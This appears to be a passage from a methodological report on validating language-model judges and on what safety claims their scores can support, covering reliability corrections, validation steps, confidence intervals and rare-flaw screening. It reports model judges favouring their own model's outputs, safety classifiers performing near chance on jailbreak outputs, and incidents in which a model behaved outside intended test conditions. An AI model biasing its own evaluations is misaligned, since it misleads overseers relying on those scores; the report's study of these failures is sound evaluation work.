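The RealDeepResearch result is still poor after the same calculation. Its annotators' average scores had a reliability of 0.76, so another annotator would match them on about 74% of pairs, while the judges with a rubric matched them on 48%. Ties and failed calls explain only part of this gap. The judges' rank correlation, which is less affected by ties, averaged only 0.32.

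The correction removes random disagreement between experts, but not any bias they share, such as a liking for length. If experts discuss a report before scoring it, their errors are no longer independent, and the correlation between their scores overstates their reliability. The correction is also imprecise in small samples. With 30 reports, an observed correlation of 0.57 between experts has a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.77, so the ceiling ranges from 0.51 to 0.88.

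Dividing by the square root of the judge's reliability as well would correct for the judge's own noise. The result estimates how good the judge would be if its scores were averaged over unlimited runs. A team that will run the judge only once or twice per report should skip this correction, because its users will receive noisy scores.

### Preference for a judge's own output

A judge may favour reports written by the same model. A high average score for those reports does not prove this, because they may be better than the others. *DEER* used GPT-5.2 as its main judge. The judge gave the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 the highest score on four of the five report-quality dimensions, but it ranked GPT-5.2 last on four of the five among the models without reasoning or search.

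A better test is to have a second judge score the same texts. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran eleven systems that propose research ideas, using several underlying models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then scored every proposal without being told which system had produced it. The table, calculated from the published averages, shows how many points higher GPT-6 Astra's scores were than Claude Opus 5.5's on five- and six-level scales. The three other models are Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash.

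| Quality | Proposals by GPT-6 Astra | Proposals by three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Importance | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Soundness | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Novelty | 0.57 | 0.30 |

GPT-6 Astra gave its own proposals about 0.3 points more for soundness and novelty than its general leniency would explain. For contribution and importance, the two columns are about equal, as they would be if it were only a more lenient judge.

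That pattern could mean that GPT-6 Astra favors its own proposals. But Claude Opus 5.5 also rated those proposals highest on average, so GPT-6 Astra may score any strong proposal higher than Opus does. Or Opus may undervalue another model's style. The two judges' scores alone can't show which explanation is right, but comparing them with experts' scores would.

A model can also influence the results by writing the rubric. In DRBench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the research questions and the hidden checklist items, and Claude Opus 5 came first among the 16 systems tested. Huang and colleagues therefore had a different model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild ten of the cases and compared four systems on both versions. Claude Opus 5 still had the highest average, but its lead fell from 0.87 to 0.34 standard deviations over Grok 4.5 and from 1.55 to 0.81 over GPT-5.6 Sol. Its average rank went from 1.2 to 1.8,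 almost level with Grok's 1.9. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and the rebuilt tasks were harder for all four systems. The change is still large enough that a team comparing systems should avoid having a model from one of their vendors write the rubric.

With expert scores, a team can measure the preference directly:

own-output preference = (J_own − H_own) − (J_other − H_other)

A judge's preference for its own model's reports is the gap between its average score and the experts' average score on those reports, minus the same gap on other reports. Suppose the judge gives its own model's reports an average of 8.0 and other reports 7.0, while the experts give them 6.5 and 6.2. The preference is 1.5 − 0.8, or 0.7 points. The subtraction removes the judge's general leniency and any real difference in quality that the experts also see. If the gaps between judge and expert have a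 standard deviation of one point, a team needs about 64 reports of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a preference of half a point.

### A validation procedure

The following steps avoid the weaknesses described above but take more expert time than calibration, because the team needs to know how well the judge ranks the reports as well as how far off its average score is.

1. Write down in advance what the scores are for and what would count as good enough. For rankings, this could be a minimum corrected correlation. For a pass mark, it could be a maximum rate of false passes.
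2. Divide the reports by topic into a development set and a test set. Use the first to write the rubric, choose the judge and adjust the prompt. Keep all the topics in the test set out of this work, since new reports on old questions are only a partial test.
3. Have two experts in the subject score every test report on each dimension. Hide the name of the system, the judge's scores and the other expert's scores. Save these first scores before any discussion, because the correction for unreliability depends on them.
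4. If two experts differ widely, ask a third to score the report, also blind. Use the extra score to improve the reference, but calculate the agreement between experts from the first two.
5. Run the judge on the test reports with the settings it will have in use, including the number of runs, and report refusals and unreadable replies separately.
6. For each dimension, publish the agreement between experts, the agreement between judge and experts, the corrected value and the difference in averages. Repeat the last of these for each system, and the agreement for short and long reports.

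The number of test reports limits what the study can establish. The table gives 95% intervals for two observed correlations between a judge and an expert.

| Test reports | Observed correlation 0.70 | Observed correlation 0.80 | Expert hours, at three hours per report and two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.45–0.85 | 0.62–0.90 | 180 |
| 60 | 0.54–0.81 | 0.69–0.88 | 360 |
| 100 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.72–0.86 | 600 |
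| 200 | 0.62–0.76 | 0.74–0.84 | 1,200 |

A judge that scores 0.70 on 60 reports has not clearly met a requirement of 0.70. Even if the observed score is 0.80, the team needs about 75 reports before the whole confidence interval is above 0.70. With a smaller budget, the team can still detect a very poor judge, but it should publish the interval so readers don't mistake a small study for strong evidence.

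Having many checklist verdicts does not make up for having few reports. DRBench Pro's 3,695 labels come from 12 reports, about 308 for each. If a judge's mistakes within a report have a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because it misreads that report's style, those labels give about as much information as 226 independent ones. Having experts check 30 items on each of 100 reports is therefore better than having them check 300 items on each of ten, although both produce 3,000 labels.

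Separate results for each dimension also help to reveal halo. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check in 1959 that applies here. The judge's accuracy scores should correlate more strongly with the experts' accuracy scores than with their clarity scores. If the correlations are 0.55 and 0.54, the judge can identify reports that experts like, but its accuracy score is little evidence of accuracy in particular. The judge's total score could still agree well with the experts' total.

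Finally, the team should examine the ten or so reports on which the judge and the experts differ most. An expert who has not seen the report before can read both sets of reasons, formatted the same way and with names removed, and say which is better supported. Sometimes the judge will have found an error that both experts missed. In other cases, like the report on the wrong streaming feature, the comparison will reveal a kind of mistake that the rubric should mention. If the team then changes the prompt, it will need fresh reports to test the new version, because these have become development reports.

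## Whether the scores can support a safety claim

Even if a judge agrees well with experts on a test set, a developer still has to work out what it can claim from the scores. Suppose a company wants to release an AI system's reports on drug interactions without having an expert read each one. A model judge rates how dangerous each report is, from 0 (harmless) to 5 (very dangerous). The company needs an argument that these ratings show the reports are safe enough to release.

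### From a score to a decision

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) sets out how to build such an argument for educational tests. In Kane's view, researchers validate a proposed interpretation or use of the scores, not the test itself. The same ratings could therefore be good enough for one purpose but not another, and a more ambitious claim needs more support. The argument has four steps.

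| Step | What the company has to show | Evidence | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Each rating follows the rubric | Raw replies, checks on the parser | The code misreads some replies |
| Generalization | Other acceptable judges, wordings and runs would give about the same rating | A G-study and a D-study | One unusually lenient judge rated everything |
| Extrapolation | The rating reflects how dangerous the report really is | Blind expert scores, planted flaws, later outcomes | The judge and the experts both overlook the same kind of error |
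| Decision | Acting on the rating does more good than harm | Rates and costs of each kind of error | The pass mark lets through too many dangerous reports |

Reliability evidence covers the generalization step. Kishore says this explicitly and adds that the later steps need comparisons with trained human raters and tests for particular biases. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, similarly says that adding questions to a benchmark and narrowing the intervals gives a better estimate of performance on that kind of question, but no information about other tasks or real use.

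The extrapolation step can fail even when a judge agrees with experts. Hardy and Kim compared 16 models' ratings of school lessons with trained observers' ratings and with how much the pupils learned. The models that agreed more with the observers did not predict learning better, and in many cases they predicted it worse. Learning gains are a noisy measure, so this evidence needs some caution. But expert ratings of drug reports are also only a stand-in for harm to patients, which is what the company cares about.

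In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects to using the word "validity" both for what a score means and for how people use it. The distinction matters when choosing a pass mark, because even if the ratings measure danger very well, the right mark depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous report than to hold back a safe one.

### Three different claims

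The company might want to make any of these claims:

- System A's reports are safer than system B's.
- The average danger rating is below a limit.
- No report has a severe flaw.

A system can satisfy a safety claim about how dangerous its reports are on average and fail one about how dangerous its worst reports are. Suppose higher scores mean more danger, and system A writes 990 reports that deserve a 0.5 and 10 that deserve a 5, while all of system B's reports deserve a 1. System A has the lower average, about 0.55 against 1, but only system A writes very dangerous reports.

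Different errors matter for each claim.

| Claim | Errors that cancel or average out | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A is safer than B | The severity of judges and wordings, if both systems get the same ones | A judge's preference for one system |
| The average is below a limit | Random noise and judges' views of particular reports | The severity of judges and wordings |
| No report has a severe flaw | Hardly any | Every flaw the judge misses |

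### Claims about an average

Grading more reports makes an average look more precise than it is. With one judge and one wording, single scores have a variance of 1.475, based on the variance components from Kishore's simulated data. The usual 95% interval for the average of 1,000 reports is therefore ±1.96 × √(1.475/1,000), or about ±0.08 points.

That interval accounts for random noise and the choice of reports, but not for the severity of the judge and the wording, which shifts all 1,000 scores together. The severity variances add up to 0.139, so severity alone contributes an uncertainty of about ±0.73 points (1.96 × √0.139), however many reports the judge grades.

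The next table compares the usual interval with intervals that include severity. The last column shows how often the usual interval would contain the average over all acceptable judges and wordings if errors were normally distributed.

| Reports | Usual interval, one judge and wording | With severity, one judge and wording | With severity, three judges and four wordings | How often the usual interval is right |
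|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.24 | ±0.77 | ±0.44 | 46% |
| 1,000 | ±0.08 | ±0.73 | ±0.40 | 16% |
| 10,000 | ±0.02 | ±0.73 | ±0.39 | 5% |

If the limit is 2 and the measured average for 1,000 reports is 1.5, the usual interval of 1.42 to 1.58 supports the claim, but the interval that includes severity runs from 0.77 to 2.23, so the average could be above the limit. The ±0.73 margin is also rough, because Kishore estimated the severity components from only three models and four wordings.

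Treating the judge as fixed would narrow the interval, but the claim would then apply only to this judge's ratings and be much less useful to a patient or a regulator.

Messing found the same problem in real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Three judges scored 4,676 of these comparisons under five wordings, and Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording as the correct value. With 100 comparisons, the usual 95% interval from one combination was reasonably accurate. With 2,000, it contained the correct value only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the average for that one judge and wording. An interval that allowed for differences between judges and wordings contained the correct value at least 95% of the time.

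The loss of coverage is much smaller than in the calculation from Kishore's components, where severity is far larger relative to the sampling error. The loss is still large enough to matter. In Messing's data on safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been, so correct intervals would be about two to three times as wide.

Expert labels can reduce the error further. In prediction-powered inference, the judge grades all N reports and experts also grade a random sample of n. The corrected average and its standard error are

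corrected average = judge's average on all reports + average of (expert − judge) on the sample

standard error = √(s²_J/N + s²_D/n)

Here s²_J is the variance of the judge's scores and s²_D is the variance of the gaps between expert and judge scores. The correction is the mean offset used in calibration, but the interval now includes the uncertainty in that offset. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 reports, experts grade 50 of them, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The 95% interval is then about ±0.23 points. If the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the interval from those 50 scores alone would be about ±0.33 points.

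The interval assumes that differences in the experts' severity average out, so several experts should share the 50 reports. The sample must also come from the reports the claim covers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a free Python package that applies this kind of correction, and cites evidence that it performs poorly with very few labels.

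### Choosing the most favourable set-up

A developer that tries many set-ups and publishes the best result will also overstate its case. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the top score. If all the variants were equally good, the highest of 27 scores would still be about two standard deviations above the average by chance.

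Messing calculated the expected gain, in Elo points, from picking the best of 27 under different scoring methods. Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a 56-point lead means winning about 58% of comparisons.

| Scoring method | Gain in the study's data (about 160 comparisons per model) | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge, one wording | 56 | 41 |
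| Three judges, five wordings | 32 | 7 |

When people vote, collecting more data removes most of the gain because random differences between voters average out. With one judge and one wording, most of the gain remains even with more data, because a variant that happens to suit that judge keeps its advantage. Averaging over several judges and wordings removes much of that advantage.

The same thing can happen without any intent to mislead. A team that keeps revising its grading prompt until the ratings "look right" may settle on a lenient one. With Kishore's components, picking the most favourable of ten independent pairings of judge and wording would be expected to move the average about 0.57 points in the developer's favour.

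The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, recommends adjusting prompts on one set of test items, reporting results from another, and recording the settings that evaluators tried and rejected. Grading new reports removes the part of any score gain from prompt adjustments that is due to random noise, but a lenient prompt will be just as lenient on the new reports. The company should therefore choose its prompt wording by comparing the judge's ratings with experts' ratings, and settle it before grading the reports that the safety claim covers.

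### Claims that severe flaws are rare

An average is little help with rare flaws. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports have a severe flaw. The judge catches 16 of them (80%) and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 (5%).

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flaw | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No severe flaw | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Screening reduced the share of reports with a severe flaw from 2% to about 0.4% (4 of the 935 that passed). But someone who reads 100 passed reports has about a one in three chance of finding at least one severe flaw.

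The catch rate of 80% is also uncertain. If it comes from a test in which the judge caught 16 of 20 labelled flaws, the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The judge could then have missed from one to nine of the flawed reports, and about 0.1% to 0.9% of passed reports could have a severe flaw.

The statistics that teams usually publish would not reveal this. The judge's verdict is correct for 94.7% of the reports, yet a judge that passed every report would be correct for 98%. Consistency across repeated runs would not reveal it either, because a judge can miss the same four flaws every time.

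More labelled flaws would narrow the interval, but finding them takes a lot of expert time. If 2% of reports contain a natural flaw, experts would have to read about 1,000 reports to find 20, which would take 3,000 hours at three hours per report. Planting flaws would take much less time but would probably make the catch rate look too high.

Experts can also read a random sample of the passed reports. If they find no severe flaw in n reports, they can be 95% confident that the rate of severe flaws among all passed reports is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, they would need to read about 300 reports without finding a severe flaw to support a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to support a rate below 0.1%. A sample can support a claim that severe flaws are rarer than a stated rate, but not that there are none.

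A second judge might help. If it has the same error rates as the first, makes independent errors, and either judge can flag a report, the pair will miss 4% of the flaws, and about 0.09% of passed reports will be flawed. The pair will also wrongly flag about 96 sound reports, up from 49 with one judge. But if both judges miss the same four flaws, more than 0.4% of passed reports will still be flawed, so the company needs to test the pair together on known flaws.

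### Judges used outside the conditions of their validation

All these calculations assume that the judge's error rates on the labelled reports also hold for new ones. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested that assumption for safety judges. They collected 6,642 human labels of how far outputs from four open-weight chatbots complied with harmful requests, in tests designed to get models to comply.

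Developers had reported that such judges agreed closely with people, but on these outputs the judges' accuracy was close to chance when the researchers balanced harmful and harmless outputs. For outputs from one model, JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on a measure where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, so changing its pass mark would not have solved the problem. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the output and the kind of harm.

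Agreement between the judges was a poor guide to accuracy. On some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with people. Three of the four judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on outputs that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the two ranges would have been similar.

The study tested older classifiers, mostly trained to detect unsafe content, on texts that were not research reports. It therefore does not show that current model judges guess at random on long reports. People also labelled only outputs that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges would probably have been more accurate on all outputs.

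Because of that selection, the labels also measure false alarms much better than missed harm. People rated only 1,437 of the flagged outputs as harmful, so about 78% of the flags were false alarms. Nobody checked the outputs that the first judge had passed, which matter most for a claim that severe flaws are rare.

A judge's false alarms can make a safe model look unsafe. If an evaluator counts a model as unsafe when any one of 20 outputs is flagged, a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate will fail a completely safe model about 64% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request and correcting the results for the judge's false-alarm rate.

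For long reports, a validation result covers only the systems and topics in the test set. The company should have experts label a new sample if it validated its judge on one system's reports and then switches to a system that writes longer or more technical ones.

### What evaluators and developers report

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, measured model judges' error against experts. They tested five models and several ways of prompting them, and found that a single prompt containing the full rubric generally worked best. These are the average errors for GPT-4.1 with that prompt, as a share of the scoring scale.

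| Texts | Average error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Students' persuasive essays | 0.134 | 0.117–0.150 |
| Chatbots' replies to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.081–0.115 |
| Answers to specialist biology questions | 0.120 | 0.086–0.163 |
| Logs of AI agents on a biology task | 0.038 | 0.019–0.060 |

Nonexpert graders had larger average errors on the essays and the biology questions (0.159 and 0.187), although the biology difference was not statistically significant in the most cautious analysis. The models are older than those in use in late 2026, so current judges may do better.

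The intervals cover only uncertainty from the choice of texts, because Dev and colleagues ran each judge once per prompt at a temperature of 0. Changing the prompt could matter far more. On the replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.436 when it used a rubric that a model had rewritten in more detail. Such a rewrite changes the prompt more than a paraphrase would, but the 95% interval around 0.098 doesn't account for either kind of change.

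An average error also doesn't show how often a judge makes a serious mistake. An error of 0.038 could mean that every score is slightly off, or that 96.2% of the scores are exactly right and 3.8% are wrong by the whole scale. A judge with the second pattern would be much more dangerous for screening. Dev and colleagues advise benchmark developers to validate their judges against experts in the field before using them.

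NIST AI 800-3, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers another source of uncertainty, the choice of questions. NIST's February 2026 announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

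For the drug company, this is the difference between a claim about the 1,000 reports it graded and a claim about all the reports the system will write. The narrower claim avoids the error from sampling reports, but not the error from the judge's severity. NIST's benchmarks mostly have set answers, so they involve little grading error, but a team that uses a model judge has to account for it.

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science deals with judges more directly. It recommends checking them against human judgements on a representative sample, keeping the judge's full logs, and reporting standard errors or intervals. For risk assessment, it suggests worst-case statistics instead of an average. It does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators still have to decide how much error is acceptable for a particular claim.

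Developers publish many of their safety claims in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Messing quotes OpenAI's GPT-5 card, from August 2025, which acknowledges that calculating intervals by resampling a model's attempts at each problem "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". This method captures variation between runs but not the variation that comes from the choice of problems or of any judge.

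Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on command-line tasks, shows how much a comparison between models can depend on which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. The published intervals cover only variation between repeated runs, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. All 16 pairs overlapped under wider intervals that allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent. Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

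Interpreting a published score also requires an accurate description of the grading. Anthropic (2026) corrected the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 25 because it had described a grading change for one benchmark that the published scores did not yet include. This error occurred at the scoring step, and an interval around the score would not have revealed it.

Some of the most important claims in system cards are expressed in words rather than numbers. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents are evidence about whether test results extrapolate, because they show how a model behaves outside the intended test conditions. A risk level expressed in words has no standard error, so readers need to know what evidence supports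 it and what would change it.

### Claims that can survive a lot of error

Model judges' scores may still support some safety claims despite the judges' errors. A comparison between two systems is easier to support than a claim about one system's absolute score, because a judge's overall severity cancels out when the same judge grades both systems under the same wording. With Kishore's components and 1,000 reports from each system, the interval is about ±0.11 points for the difference between the two averages and ±0.73 for a single average.

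This holds only if the judge doesn't favour one of the systems. If its leniency towards each system varies independently with a standard deviation of just 0.1 points, the interval for the difference widens to about ±0.30. The company should avoid judges from either system's developer and use expert scores to check that the judge is similarly lenient towards both systems. A ranking also doesn't show that the better system is safe enough to use.

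A large margin can make up for an imprecise judge. Suppose the limit is 3 and the average rating is 1. With one judge and one wording, the two-point gap is more than five standard errors. Even if the severity of judges and wordings had five times the variance that Kishore estimated, the interval would be about ±1.6 points and the claim would still hold. A small pilot with several judges may then be enough, and the company can spend its expert hours on severe flaws instead.

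A judge that errs towards caution can also support a safety claim. Suppose it catches 99% of severe flaws and wrongly flags 30% of sound reports. It would pass 686 of the 1,000 reports, and only about 0.03% of those would be flawed. Experts would have to read the 314 flagged reports, which would take about 940 hours instead of the 3,000 for all 1,000. But to show that the judge catches at least 99% of severe flaws, a team would have to test it on about 300 labelled flaws with no misses, so most teams could justify only a weaker claim.

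Whether a judge's errors are cautious depends on the safety claim. False alarms like those in the study by Schwinn and colleagues make a system look more dangerous than it is. If a judge misses almost no harmful outputs and flags 4% of all outputs, the true rate of harmful outputs is unlikely to be much above 4%. But if an older system triggers more false alarms than a newer one, the improvement in safety will look larger than it is.

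Calibration can also remove a margin of safety, as it did for the strict essay judge whose false passes rose once its scores were corrected. The company should therefore measure false passes and false fails again after calibrating.

### What a claim must disclose

Anyone who bases a safety claim on a model judge's scores should publish the following:

- **The claim.** Say whether it is a comparison, an average or a rate of severe flaws, which reports it covers and what decision depends on it.
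- **The instrument.** Give the rubric, every prompt wording, the model versions, the settings, the dates and the rule for combining scores. Keep the raw replies so that others can check them.
- **The acceptable conditions.** State which judges and wordings the claim is meant to generalize over and which ones are fixed.
- **The alternatives tried.** Say how many judges, prompts and versions of the system the team tested, and how it chose the published ones.
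- **The error that matches the claim.** For an average, include the severity of judges and wordings in the interval. For a comparison, include any difference in how judges treat the two systems. Give the variance components with their own intervals.
- **The comparison with experts.** Report how many experts scored how many reports, how the team chose those reports, how well the experts agreed with one another and how far the judge's average was from theirs for each system.
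- **The record on severe flaws.** Give the number of known flaws in the test, the number the judge missed and the interval for the catch rate. Say whether the flaws were natural or planted, and how many passed reports experts read.
- **Missing scores.** Report refusals and unreadable replies, and whether the conclusion survives if every missing score is the worst possible one.
- **Tests for bias.** List the tests for halo, order, length and preference for a judge's own output, with their results.
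- **The limits of the claim.** Name the changes that would require new validation, such as an update to the judge, a new research system or a new subject area.
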